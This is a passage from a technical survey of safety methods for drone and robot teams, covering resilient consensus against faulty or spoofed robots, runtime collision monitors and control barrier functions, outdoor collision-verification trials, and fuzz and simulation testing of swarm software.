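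Checking whether an existing network is robust enough is much harder, because the definition covers every possible pair of groups. Eight drones form 3,025 such pairs, and 30 drones form about 100 trillion. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that no known method for a more general version of the check stays fast as networks grow, and argues for layouts that guarantee enough robustness by design. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) treats radio links as uncertain and positions the robots to maximize the chance that the network is robust enough.

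Drones cannot hold a fixed layout during a search because they have to move as they search. If each robot stops receiving messages from up to *k* of its neighbours, the network's robustness falls by at most *k*. The eight fully connected drones therefore still pass the test for *F* = 1 if each loses one neighbour, but may fail it if each loses two.

Temporary link losses do less harm than permanent ones. The robots can still agree if the network is robust enough at least once in every fixed number of steps, however large that number is. In the simulation with 14 robots, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links at random in nine steps out of every ten. W-MSR still brought the honest robots to agreement, though more slowly, whereas plain averaging let the bad robot pull them outside the range of their starting values. A drone that spends a minute behind the ridge therefore delays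 agreement, but a group that never reconnects may settle on its own value.

### When the guess about *F* is wrong

If *F* is too low, false values distort the average. Suppose the drone that holds 10 receives 9, 11 and two reports of 100, with *F* = 1. It discards the 9 and one of the 100s, then averages the rest with its own 10 to get 40.3. If *F* is too high, the robots discard too many of one another's reports. The drone in the table discards every report at *F* = 3, and the team divided by the ridge cannot agree at *F* = 2 even though none of its members send false values.

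Nobody knows the right value of *F* before take-off. Prorok and colleagues list assuming known adversaries as one of the drawbacks of robust design, and *F* is such an assumption. Researchers call W-MSR "resilient consensus", but under the definitions Prorok and colleagues propose, it is robust rather than resilient because its designers bound the threat in advance.

The bound can also fail all at once. If a flaw in the shared software makes all eight drones misread the wind in the same way, every value is wrong and there is no range of correct values to stay within. The bound can also fail in a *Sybil attack*, where one intruder poses as many robots. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes this as a way to gain disproportionate influence over a network. W-MSR counts identities, so a single transmitter using five names uses up an allowance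 of five false robots.

### Checking who is speaking

A robot can easily put a false identity in a message, but the radio signal itself is harder to fake because it comes from a particular place. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work by Gil and co-authors that uses this fact to detect false identities. A robot profiles each transmission by measuring how strongly the signal arrives from each direction. Messages from one transmitter have very similar profiles even when they carry different names. The robot uses this similarity to score how likely each sender is to be a separate, genuine robot. Yemini and colleagues report that genuine and spoofed senders had widely separated scores in both analysis and physical experiments.

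*Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* argues that measuring direction this way requires bulky equipment with several antennas, a serious drawback on a small drone. Its alternative, ScatterID, uses one antenna and a set of small tags that reflect radio signals in turn. The reflections carry traces of how the sender moves, which help distinguish real robots from invented ones.

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio measurements always contain noise, so checks based on them can only offer probabilities. It proposes a method without this weakness for cases where an intruder copies an existing robot's identity. All the copies carry the same digital signature as the original, so the team can treat them as one source, however many there are.

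### Consensus with trust values

Yemini and colleagues take such scores as given and ask what a team can achieve with them. Each message from robot *j* to robot *i* comes with a trust value α between 0 and 1, where 1/2 carries no information. Robot *i* keeps a running total for each neighbour,

β = Σ (α − 1/2),

and trusts the neighbour as long as β is not negative. It averages only the values of neighbours it trusts and gives the rest no weight at all.

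Their analysis rests on a few assumptions. The honest robots must form a connected network among themselves, without relying on bad robots to pass messages on. The trust values must average more than 1/2 for honest neighbours and less than 1/2 for bad ones. And each reading must be independent of the others. If the average differs from 1/2 by *d*, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour after *n* readings is at most

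e^(−2*nd*²).

If honest robots average 0.7, *d* is 0.2, and 38 readings bring the chance of wrongly distrusting one of them below 5%. If they average 0.6, it takes 150 readings.

The chance of error falls so fast that, with probability one, each honest robot makes only a finite number of mistakes. From some point on, every honest robot judges all its neighbours correctly. The bad robots then have no influence, and the honest ones converge on a common value. This is the main theorem, and it holds for any number of bad robots. Without trust values, honest robots are guaranteed to be able to agree only if the number of bad robots is less than half the network's connectivity, according to a classical result that Yemini and colleagues cite.

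Suppose five of the eight drones are bad, which is more than W-MSR could withstand even with every drone in contact. Each of the three honest drones must judge the other seven, making 21 judgements in all. If trust values average 0.7 for honest drones and 0.3 for bad ones, 76 readings per judgement are enough to bring the chance of any wrong judgement below 5%. If each honest drone gets one reading per second from every other drone, that takes about a minute and a quarter.

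Bad robots can still introduce errors before the others identify them, and some of that error may remain in the final value. Yemini and colleagues therefore let the robots watch one another for a while before they start averaging. The bound on the lasting error shrinks exponentially with the length of this wait. Waiting a minute or two is practical in a half-hour search, but not when drones need to agree on how to avoid a collision.

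On a hillside, the assumption most likely to fail is that the readings are independent. If a cliff reflects one drone's signal, it may distort every reading in the same way while both drones stay where they are. The 76 readings would then give little more information than one. Yemini and colleagues tested their consensus method in simulation, so the physical experiments support the detection of spoofed identities but not the performance of a whole team that relies on it. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) extends the method to attacks that vary at random, and *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) adds a robot's confidence in its trust judgements.

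Drone three has a fogged lens, but it would pass every radio check because it is a genuine robot with a single identity. Trust values for its search results would have to come from another source, such as a second drone's camera. The mathematics of Yemini and colleagues allows this as long as the values meet its assumptions.

### Certificates and changing scores

A team can also control who joins it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a conceptual framework, proposed by Lassfolk and Kari, for swarms whose drones come from different members of a coalition. A drone needs a certificate before it may enter the swarm and exchange information. This would make it harder for an outsider to join using invented identities, but a certificate issued before take-off cannot reveal faults that develop later, such as a fogged lens.

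Scores that change during the mission could in principle respond to that. Borghoff and colleagues also describe SHIELD, a system in which robots adjust their trust in one another as evidence comes in, respond to intrusions and call on a human when certain events occur. The evidence for SHIELD comes from simulated swarms under several kinds of attack.

In their own system, Borghoff and colleagues instead require different kinds of sensor to agree. They simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against intruding aircraft. The software sent the vehicles out only if radar and radio detection agreed within three seconds, a camera confirmed the finding within another three, and a human supervisor gave permission. In 60 trials with contradictory, badly timed or unauthorised evidence, the software launched no missions. However, the team could confirm a threat only where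 the sensor with the narrowest coverage could detect it.

The simulation also showed that old information could be treated as new. When the software combined several reports, it stamped the result with the current time, so a confirmed finding could rest on camera evidence about two seconds old and still count as fresh for another ten. Borghoff and colleagues describe a fix, passing on the age of the oldest evidence, but had not yet applied it. On the hillside, a "clear" report would also need to include that age, since a walker can move into a strip after a drone has searched it.

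The team could also avoid much of the trouble from drone three by requiring two different drones to search a strip before counting it as clear. If the drones swap lanes between the sweeps they already have to make, a drone with a clear lens will cover drone three's strip with almost no extra flying.

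## Collision guarantees at run time, and how they fared outdoors

If the eight drones swap lanes between sweeps, their paths cross, and they could collide at each crossing. Test flights alone could never show that these crossings are as safe as passenger aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers therefore try to prove that the drones cannot collide under certain conditions, and to enforce those conditions during the flight.

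### A simple monitor over a complex controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each command from a complex controller before it takes effect, and a simple backup takes over if the command would break a safety limit. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so the complex controller can be a neural network or a person, and developers can update it without invalidating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers, but they warn that developers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

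In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a safeguard on the Boeing 777, in which a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

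Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. A simple backup can protect against faults that a second copy of the same software would share. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) finds that such shared faults are common in learned components. Engineers normally have to verify the backup before the flight. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that checks during the flight can replace this step, and applied the idea to robot teams and groups of F-16s.

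The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a group of small robots, uses runtime assurance to protect the robots from collisions. A monitor changes the commands sent to the robots only when a collision is imminent, according to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016).

The difficulty is deciding when the monitor should take over. Suppose two drones must stay at least 5 metres apart. If they are 29 metres apart but closing at 20 metres a second, they meet the limit but may already be unable to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that meet the limit now, from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can keep meeting it. The monitor has to act before the drones leave the safe set. Control barrier functions and reachable sets are two ways to calculate when that is.

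### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, *h*, assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the robot has at least one possible command that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near zero and not at all at zero. With the simplest choice, α(*h*) = *h*, the value can shrink by at most a fixed proportion each second, so it never becomes negative.

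The monitor lets the complex controller's command through if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. Ames and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If noise or a modelling error pushes it out, the inequality forces *h* to rise again, which brings the system back towards the safe set.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, built such a function for two robots from their braking distance. It is

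*h* = √(2*A*(*d* − *D*)) − *c*,

where *d* is the gap between the robots, *D* the minimum distance, *A* their combined maximum braking and *c* the speed at which they are closing. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop a distance *D* apart.

Let two of the hillside drones fly straight at each other at 10 metres a second each, so that *c* is 20. Each can brake at 4 m/s², which makes *A* equal to 8, and *D* is 5 metres. With α(*h*) = *h*, the monitor acts as follows:

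| Gap | Highest safe closing speed | *h* | Braking required from each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 m | 40 m/s | 20 | None |
| 41 m | 24 m/s | 4 | 1.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s² (the maximum) |

The monitor first commands gentle braking when the drones are about 48 metres apart. If they were still closing at 20 metres a second when they were 30 metres apart, it would have to command full braking.

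The proof assumes that each robot knows the other's relative position and velocity, and that its own acceleration follows commands immediately, up to a known limit. Wang and colleagues tested the method on one larger and three small ground robots. *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (2017) reports a trial with five drones.

Delay can break the guarantee. Suppose each drone knows its own position but uses the other's last reported position without correcting for the delay. If the report is half a second old, the true gap is 5 metres shorter than the drone calculates, an error as large as the minimum distance itself.

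### When the constraints contradict one another

Eight drones form 28 pairs, and every pair has its own inequality. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, point out that these inequalities can conflict, since moving away from one neighbour may mean moving towards another. Each drone in their model has three control inputs, so a team of seven has 21 inputs, the same as its number of pairs. Above seven, the pairs outnumber the inputs by a growing margin, which makes a contradiction more likely in a crowd, though not inevitable. The guarantee no longer holds when no command satisfies every inequality.

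Zhong and colleagues reduced the conflicts by adding a constraint that encourages each drone to keep all the others on the same side of it. They simulated 50 to 150 drones in three kinds of dense encounter, running each case 100 times. With the extra constraint, between 95.6% and 100% of drones reached their destinations without a collision, compared with 89% to 98% under two earlier barrier-function methods. The lowest figures came from 150 drones in two groups meeting head-on. Even with the extra constraint, some control steps had no solution.

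The tests also delayed the drones' information by 1 to 5 seconds. In two of the three encounters, success with 150 drones fell only from about 96% to just above 92%. It fell further in the third, where drones flew directly at each other and had less time to react. Teams of four, six and eight real drones also avoided collisions, but they flew under a motion-capture system, which tracks positions far more precisely than GPS.

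Horaira proves a collision guarantee for the light-show drones that holds for any number of them, however many disappear or join. The drones must start far enough apart, random disturbances must stay within a fixed bound, and each drone's collision filter must find a permitted position at every step. The last condition is easier to meet in Horaira's model than on the hillside, because a drone in the model can stay where it is. The theorem limits how far a drone moves in one step but not how abruptly it may stop, whereas a real drone flying at 10 metres a second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop.

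### Reachable sets

A *reachable set* contains every state a system could enter within a given time. In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) had each drone calculate its own reachable set and broadcast it to the others.

The calculation begins with a box around the drone's measured position and velocity, large enough to cover the GPS error. For a short time step, the software pushes each face of the box outwards as far as the motion model allows. It repeats this until the box covers the next two seconds. Shorter steps give a tighter box but need more computing, so the software keeps halving the step and recalculating until it runs out of computing time.

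A drone that receives a box compares it with its own. Tran and colleagues prove that if the two do not overlap, the drones cannot collide before either box expires. In one example, a drone could rule out a collision with a neighbour for the next 1.645 seconds. If the boxes do overlap, the alarm may be false, because a box covers more space than the drone will use.

That proof holds only if the GPS error stays within its stated bound, the drones' clocks agree to within a known error (3 milliseconds in the tests), and each box arrives before it expires. In simulations with eight drones, messages took only 1 to 3 milliseconds on average. The motion model must also be right. The software projects the drone's current command two seconds ahead, but the controller issues a new command every 0.2 seconds, so a sudden change of course could take the drone outside its box.

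| Proof | Sensing | Dynamics | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise barrier function (Wang and colleagues) | Relative position and velocity known | Acceleration follows commands at once, up to a known limit | None |
| Collision filter (Horaira) | Every drone within a fixed range detected | Bounded movement and disturbance in each step | None within a step |
| Broadcast boxes (Tran and colleagues) | GPS error within a known bound | Motion stays within the model's predictions | Each box arrives before it expires, and clocks nearly agree |

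Some planning methods account for communication delay. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust MADER* that most existing planners for robot teams assume perfect communication. In their method, a drone publishes a new path in two stages, with a waiting period in which it checks for conflicts. The method produced collision-free paths in 100% of simulated runs, compared with 83% for the next best method of its type. The waiting period helps only if messages about conflicting paths arrive before it ends.

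### Eight drones outdoors

Few researchers have tested such methods outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarm control, verification and task management, published over five years at four robotics and control conferences. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1%, about three papers, used more than three drones outdoors. Journals and specialist field-robotics meetings may publish a higher share of outdoor experiments, but the shortage in this sample is large.

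Phillips and colleagues adapted the broadcast-box method to eight identical small drones, each with a GPS receiver, a cheap onboard computer and a low-power radio. Every 0.5 seconds, each drone calculated a box for the next 4 seconds and broadcast it. The boxes allowed for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 metres per second in velocity. When a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station cleared it to continue.

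In each test, the drones first followed a target on the ground at a site of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered them all to the same point at the same height, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have hit each other, and avoided every one. At the design's top speed of 10 metres a second, a drone flies 32 metres in that time.

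In the first set of flights, calculating a box took up to 16 milliseconds instead of the intended 5, because the program started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. Phillips and colleagues added a prediction of how long the next round would take, and the worst case fell to about 5 milliseconds.

The radios were a much bigger problem. Average delays were between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, at least a hundred times longer than in the simulations by Tran and colleagues. Every message that arrived in the first phase did so within a second, but the slowest in the second phase took 2.77 seconds. Only about 60% of messages arrived at all. The six drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026) also flew for about two hours in total without a collision, but they lost just 0.2% of their messages.

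The original proof also gives weaker support to the outdoor version, whose printed motion model assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity. A drone that accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² will be 16 metres from its predicted position after 4 seconds, but the error allowances add up to only 7.5 metres. Computing a new box every half second limits the effect of this error, but the proof requires each box to contain every possible path, and the drone can leave these boxes.

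### Can five messages give 99% detection?

The software checks for a collision only when a box arrives. If a drone receives nothing from a neighbour, it keeps flying as if the way were clear, even after the neighbour's last box has expired.

Braking whenever a box expired would be safer, but with these radios the team would stop too often to search a hillside. With a half-second delay, a box expires without a replacement if the next seven messages are all lost. If 40% of messages are lost independently, this would happen about once every nine seconds somewhere among the 56 sender–receiver pairs.

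Phillips and colleagues rely on repetition instead. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99.

From this they conclude that the drones have a 99% chance of detecting a collision if five messages fit into the time available. The calculation is correct only if messages are lost independently, but losses tend to come in bursts, as missed heartbeats do. In the flight measurements of *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), data rates swung between almost nothing and 35 megabits a second as the direct radio link between aircraft dropped and returned. *Enabling On-Demand Cyber-Physical Control Applications with UAV Access Points* (2022) represents interference, fading and congestion with the *Gilbert–Elliott model*, in which a link switches between a good state and a bad one.

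The same average loss can then give a very different result. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated communication tests, uses a link that loses 2% of messages in its good state and 95% in its bad one. To lose 40% overall, the link must be in its bad state about 41% of the time. If it stays in one state while a drone sends five messages, the chance of losing all five is 0.41 × 0.95⁵, or about 32%. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore about 68%, compared with 99% if each message were lost independently.

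This is an illustration, since Phillips and colleagues do not report how their losses clustered. The simulations in *AgentComm-Bench* show a milder effect in the same direction. When 80% of messages were lost, robots that sent each message twice completed 21.9% of their waypoints if losses were independent and 17.5% if they came in bursts, because a burst usually destroyed both copies. Robots that sent each message only once did worse, completing 8.3% with bursts.

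The outdoor team may have had a perfect score partly because all eight drones flew to the same point. Each could receive up to seven boxes every half second, and a single overlapping box would make it brake. If losses were independent, all seven boxes would be lost only 0.16% of the time. When just two drones cross paths, each can receive a useful box only from the other.

### A sign error in the timing rule

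Phillips and colleagues also derive a rule for how often the drones must send their boxes. Let *T* be the time that a box looks ahead, τ the broadcast delay and *T*ᵥ the interval between messages. When the first box arrives, *T* − τ remains before the collision. Each lost message uses up another *T*ᵥ, so the time left when the fifth message arrives is *T* − τ − 4*T*ᵥ. Their equation 11 sets this to zero, which gives

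*T*ᵥ = (*T* − τ)/4.

However, their equation 12 is printed as (τ + *T*)/4. The plus sign must be a mistake, because it would let drones with slower radios send their boxes less often.

The correction matters for the slowest messages. With a typical delay of 0.5 seconds, the corrected rule allows up to 0.88 seconds between messages, so the 0.5-second interval used outdoors is short enough. With the worst delay of 2.77 seconds, the corrected limit is about 0.31 seconds, while the printed formula would have allowed 1.69 seconds. The outdoor interval is too long in this case. Only three messages fit into the time available, which lowers the chance of receiving at least one to about 94%, even if losses are independent.

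Even the corrected rule lets the time to collision run down to zero, leaving no time to brake. A drone flying at a constant 10 metres a second covers its 12.5-metre stopping distance in 1.25 seconds. Adding that to the worst delay gives 4.02 seconds, slightly more than the box's 4-second look-ahead, so no sending rate is fast enough when a message is that late. A longer look-ahead would leave more time, but make the boxes larger and cause more false alarms when drones fly close together.

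### What 140 successes support

If the 140 forced collisions were independent trials, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2%, with 95% confidence. A system that missed 1% of collisions would still have a 24% chance of detecting all 140. The results are therefore consistent with the claimed 99%, but also with a somewhat lower figure.

There may not have been 140 separate trials. The abstract reports 140 outdoor vehicle flights, 48 of which came from six swarm flights of eight drones each. Another passage refers to 140 flights across six swarm deployments, and the results give 140 as the number of deliberate attempts to force a collision. One order to converge sends up to eight drones to the same point. If each drone counted as a separate attempt, 140 attempts could represent as few as 18 orders, and 18 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 15%.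 If the six swarm flights were the only independent trials, the bound would be 39%.

Phillips and colleagues also improved the software between the two phases, so the trials did not all test the same system. In every attempt, the drones converged on a single point. The results are good evidence that the method can work on cheap hardware outdoors, but little basis for predicting how often it would fail when two drones cross paths behind a ridge.

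The flight controller and the collision monitor also rely on the same GPS position. If a jammer or a faulty receiver shifts that position by more than 1.5 metres, the drone flies to the wrong place and broadcasts a box with the same error. A separate sensor, such as a camera or a radio that measures the distance between drones directly, could help the monitor detect the error.

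## Simulation and laboratory tests of unfamiliar situations

The outdoor collision tests covered only one kind of encounter, but testers can simulate thousands without breaking anything. They use simulation mostly to find failures, which requires different tests than estimating how often failures happen.

In *fault injection*, testers break something on purpose and watch the result. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025), a simulator of low-altitude drone traffic, can simulate a stopped motor or a broken propeller. To test the hillside team, a tester might switch off drone five after the first ten minutes of the search.

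*Randomised testing* sets conditions such as the wind, the walker's position and the moment of a fault by chance. It can find combinations that nobody thought of, but it is slow. One detailed simulated flight takes several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). If each flight takes five minutes, finding a failure that occurs in one out of 1,000 random scenarios takes about 83 hours of computing on average.

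*Guided search* uses the result of each run to choose the next. If two drones pass 6 metres apart in one run and 4 metres apart in another, the search makes further changes to the second run because the drones came closer to colliding. Software engineers call testing with many altered inputs *fuzzing*, and most of the tools for swarms are guided fuzzers.

### Searching for flaws in swarm software

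Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) observed in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* that people often considered swarms dependable on little evidence, and that hardly anyone had written about how to test them. A later dissertation, *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, describes Swarmbug, which debugs badly chosen settings, and a fuzzer that searches for flaws in the algorithms' logic.

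Jung, Ahad and colleagues explain in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* why ordinary fuzzing works poorly on robots. An ordinary fuzzer looks for inputs that make a program run new lines of code, but a robot's control loop runs most of its code within a few tests, and its behaviour depends on the numbers passing through that code. Their tool therefore adds a drone that interferes with the team without ramming it, then repeats the simulation with one factor altered at a time to measure how much each neighbour, obstacle or intruder contributed to each drone's movements. It uses these measurements to guide testing towards behaviour that earlier tests did not produce.

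A mission counted as failed if a drone crashed into an object or a teammate, or if the mission took more than about twice its normal time. Jung and colleagues tested four algorithms, with teams of 4 to 15 drones, for 24 hours each. They found 42 flaws, and the algorithms' developers acknowledged all of them. Four examples show how ordinary the mistakes were:

| Flaw | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
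| The auction still gives tasks to crashed drones | The team waits forever | Take tasks back from crashed drones |
| The pull towards the group grows without limit | A stray drone hits a wall while rejoining | Cap the pull and give obstacles more weight |
| Drones react too strongly to outside objects | They swerve into one another | Reduce the sensitivity |
| A drone picks a detour without checking it | It hits a second obstacle | Sense the surroundings first |

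Even without an attacker, the auction flaw would stop the hillside search if one drone hit a cliff. The repairs also interfered with one another. In one algorithm, giving obstacles more weight often left the swarm stuck until Jung and colleagues added a second repair. Two other repairs conflicted until the researchers adjusted the settings by hand.

The 42 flaws cannot be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. Jung and colleagues began with 46 published algorithms, but 20 would not run or were incomplete, and 22 either lacked real cooperation or had no way to add an outside object, which left four.

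The original SwarmFuzz tool (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) searches for cases in which one drone's false position leads a neighbour to fly into an obstacle, while the first drone stays safe. This happens when the rule for keeping formation outweighs the rule for avoiding obstacles. The tool looks for deliberate attacks, but a faulty receiver could in principle produce the same error.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, report that a tool for finding these attacks succeeded in 48.8% of its searches on one control algorithm and in none on another. It failed on the second because it measured the drones' influence on one another in a way that did not suit that algorithm's formation, and because its search needed careful tuning. An improved version found weaknesses in both algorithms, with average success rates of 60.2% and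 86.5%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tool can find known flaws in similar software.

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores how close the whole swarm is to breaking five rules, which limit distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration and spacing between neighbours, and require steady progress towards the goal. The tool then varies the position of an intruding drone to lower the score until drones collide, crash or miss their deadline. Across three algorithms, Zhou and colleagues report average gains of 17.75% in effectiveness and 38.4% in efficiency over the best earlier tool.

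Three of the five printed scoring formulas seem to contain mistakes. If neighbours must stay between 5 and 30 metres apart and two drones are 2 metres apart, the score should be the smaller of 2 − 5 and 30 − 2, which is −3. The printed formula takes the larger, which gives a good score of 28. The formulas for acceleration and progress have their signs reversed. These may be misprints that are absent from the released code, but anyone rebuilding the tool from the paper would need to correct them.

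Zhou and colleagues reproduced some of the flaws on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* also tested two well-known collision-avoidance algorithms in two simulators and on Crazyflies, and reported five design flaws. Flights with drones this small can confirm that a flaw is not an artefact of the simulator, but they reveal little about how a larger drone behaves in mountain wind.

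### What the testing competitions measured

The UAV Testing Competition began in 2024 and ran at two software-testing conferences in both 2025 and 2026. Entrants write programs that place obstacles in the path of one simulated drone. The aim, according to the *Competition Overview*, is to provoke "a crash or unsafe flight by the autopilot". A flight counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

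Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a *surrogate* to reduce the number of slow simulations. The surrogate is a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to two boxes, given their size, position and angle. They trained it on 2,716 simulated flights along one straight path. For a new mission, their software rotates and shifts the map until one leg of the route matches the training path. It then generates many box layouts, keeps a varied set with a predicted clearance below 1.5 metres, and runs only those in the full simulator.

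The method produced 375 critical flights from 900 simulations, or 42%, compared with about 10% for the random generator that supplied the training data. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the random generator's figure comes from the training path, not the competition's missions. Including the training flights, Shrinah and colleagues used 9.6 simulations for every critical flight on the competition's missions, about the same as the random generator's 10.2. The method saves much computing time only if testers reuse the network on many more missions.

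The network's predictions were also less accurate on new routes:

| Route | Typical prediction error | Critical flights |
|---|---|---|
| Training path | 0.50 m | 10% (random layouts) |
| Crosses the obstacle area once | 0.71 m | 49% |
| Crosses it twice | 1.35 m | 34% |
| Crosses it three times | 1.46 m | 42% |

On the last route, the error was almost 1.5 metres, the threshold that separates a critical flight from a safe one. Shrinah and colleagues attribute this to the extra crossings, where the drone can encounter the same boxes again on a leg that the network has no information about.

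Under the 2026 rules, their obstacle layouts were the most varied on all three missions, but the resulting flight paths ranked only third for variety on one mission and fourth on the other two. A hundred different layouts may therefore test the drone's reaction to much the same situation. The software chose the layouts to cause trouble, so the 42% does not show how often the drone would fail in service.

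*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) uses language models to propose test scenarios and analyse the flight logs. It leaves the analysis of swarms to future work.

### When an unfamiliar input is dangerous

Testers can easily vary the boxes in a drone's path by changing numerical parameters. The possible inputs to a learned component, such as the hillside team's person detector, are harder to list because they include every image the cameras might take.

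Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of an out-of-distribution input. Some compare two datasets, such as daytime images used for training and night images encountered in use. Others ask which inputs a particular trained model can handle reliably. The two approaches can give different answers, since a model trained on daytime images may still fail on a daytime image of a kind that was rare in its training set.

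Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone fails to recognise a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The detector makes the same kind of mistake both times, but only the second is likely to cause a collision.

The hillside drones need 12.5 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres a second. If a tree is 30 metres ahead, a drone has 17.5 metres, or 1.75 seconds, to recognise the danger and start braking. A camera that delivers ten images a second gives it 17 chances to detect the tree, so one missed detection hardly matters if the misses are independent. They may not be, because a detector trained in daylight can miss the same tree in every image at dusk. Sinha and colleagues list such runs of related errors as an open problem.

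A robot can also create unfamiliar inputs by changing its own behaviour. If engineers collect training data on slow, cautious flights and then let the drone fly fast, other aircraft may react in ways that are missing from that data. A drone can also adjust its behaviour to reduce this risk, for example by avoiding sharp manoeuvres where it has little data.

A monitor for the hillside's person detector could work as follows:

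1. The detector turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features.
2. The monitor measures how far that list lies from those of the training images.
3. Before the flight, engineers set an alarm threshold that 99% of ordinary images stay below.
4. During the flight, an image above the threshold raises an alarm, and the team decides what to do about it.

A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a team. Eight drones that each check one image a second will check 14,400 images in half an hour and raise about 144 false alarms, or nearly five a minute. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the images were independent. But at the search speed of 50 kilometres an hour, images taken a second apart share about half their ground, so one odd rock can set off two or more alarms. Waiting for three also delays the warning by two seconds, which is acceptable for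 a missed walker but too long for the tree. Engineers can measure missed alarms only on the kinds of unfamiliar images they thought to collect, so tests with fog don't show how many alarms would be missed in snow.

A robot's response to an unfamiliar situation must suit the decision it is making. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a delivery drone with a dangerously inaccurate detector should land or continue in a limited way, but they warn that a blind landing could put it on a busy road. On the hillside, the dangerous decision is to mark a strip as clear, so the safest response to unfamiliar images is to keep flying and record the strip as "not searched". Alarms for unfamiliar images could also finally reveal the fog on drone three's lens. If the fog makes its images unusual enough, the alarms will continue along the whole strip, whereas an odd rock sets off only a few.

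### Comparing two robot policies

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Most policies serve one task, but developers are now training *generalist* policies that use camera images and instructions in words to control a robot through many tasks. Chen and colleagues list OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1 as examples. Sinha and colleagues say such a policy is hard to test for home use because every household has different clothes, pots and pans, so each robot delivered to a customer faces unfamiliar conditions.

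Trials in unfamiliar buildings therefore need care in counting. Suppose a robot succeeds in 24 out of 30 trials, ten in each of three new buildings. If all 30 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 63% to 90%. But a building with dim corridors lowers the results of all ten of its trials together. With *m* trials in each building and a correlation ρ between trials in the same one, *n* trials are worth only

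*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 30 trials are worth about eight, and the interval widens to roughly 46% to 95%. Thirty buildings with one trial each would say far more about the next building than three buildings with ten.

Comparing two policies takes still more trials. About 200 independent trials of each policy give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 80%. At ten minutes a trial, the 400 trials take about 67 hours of robot time.

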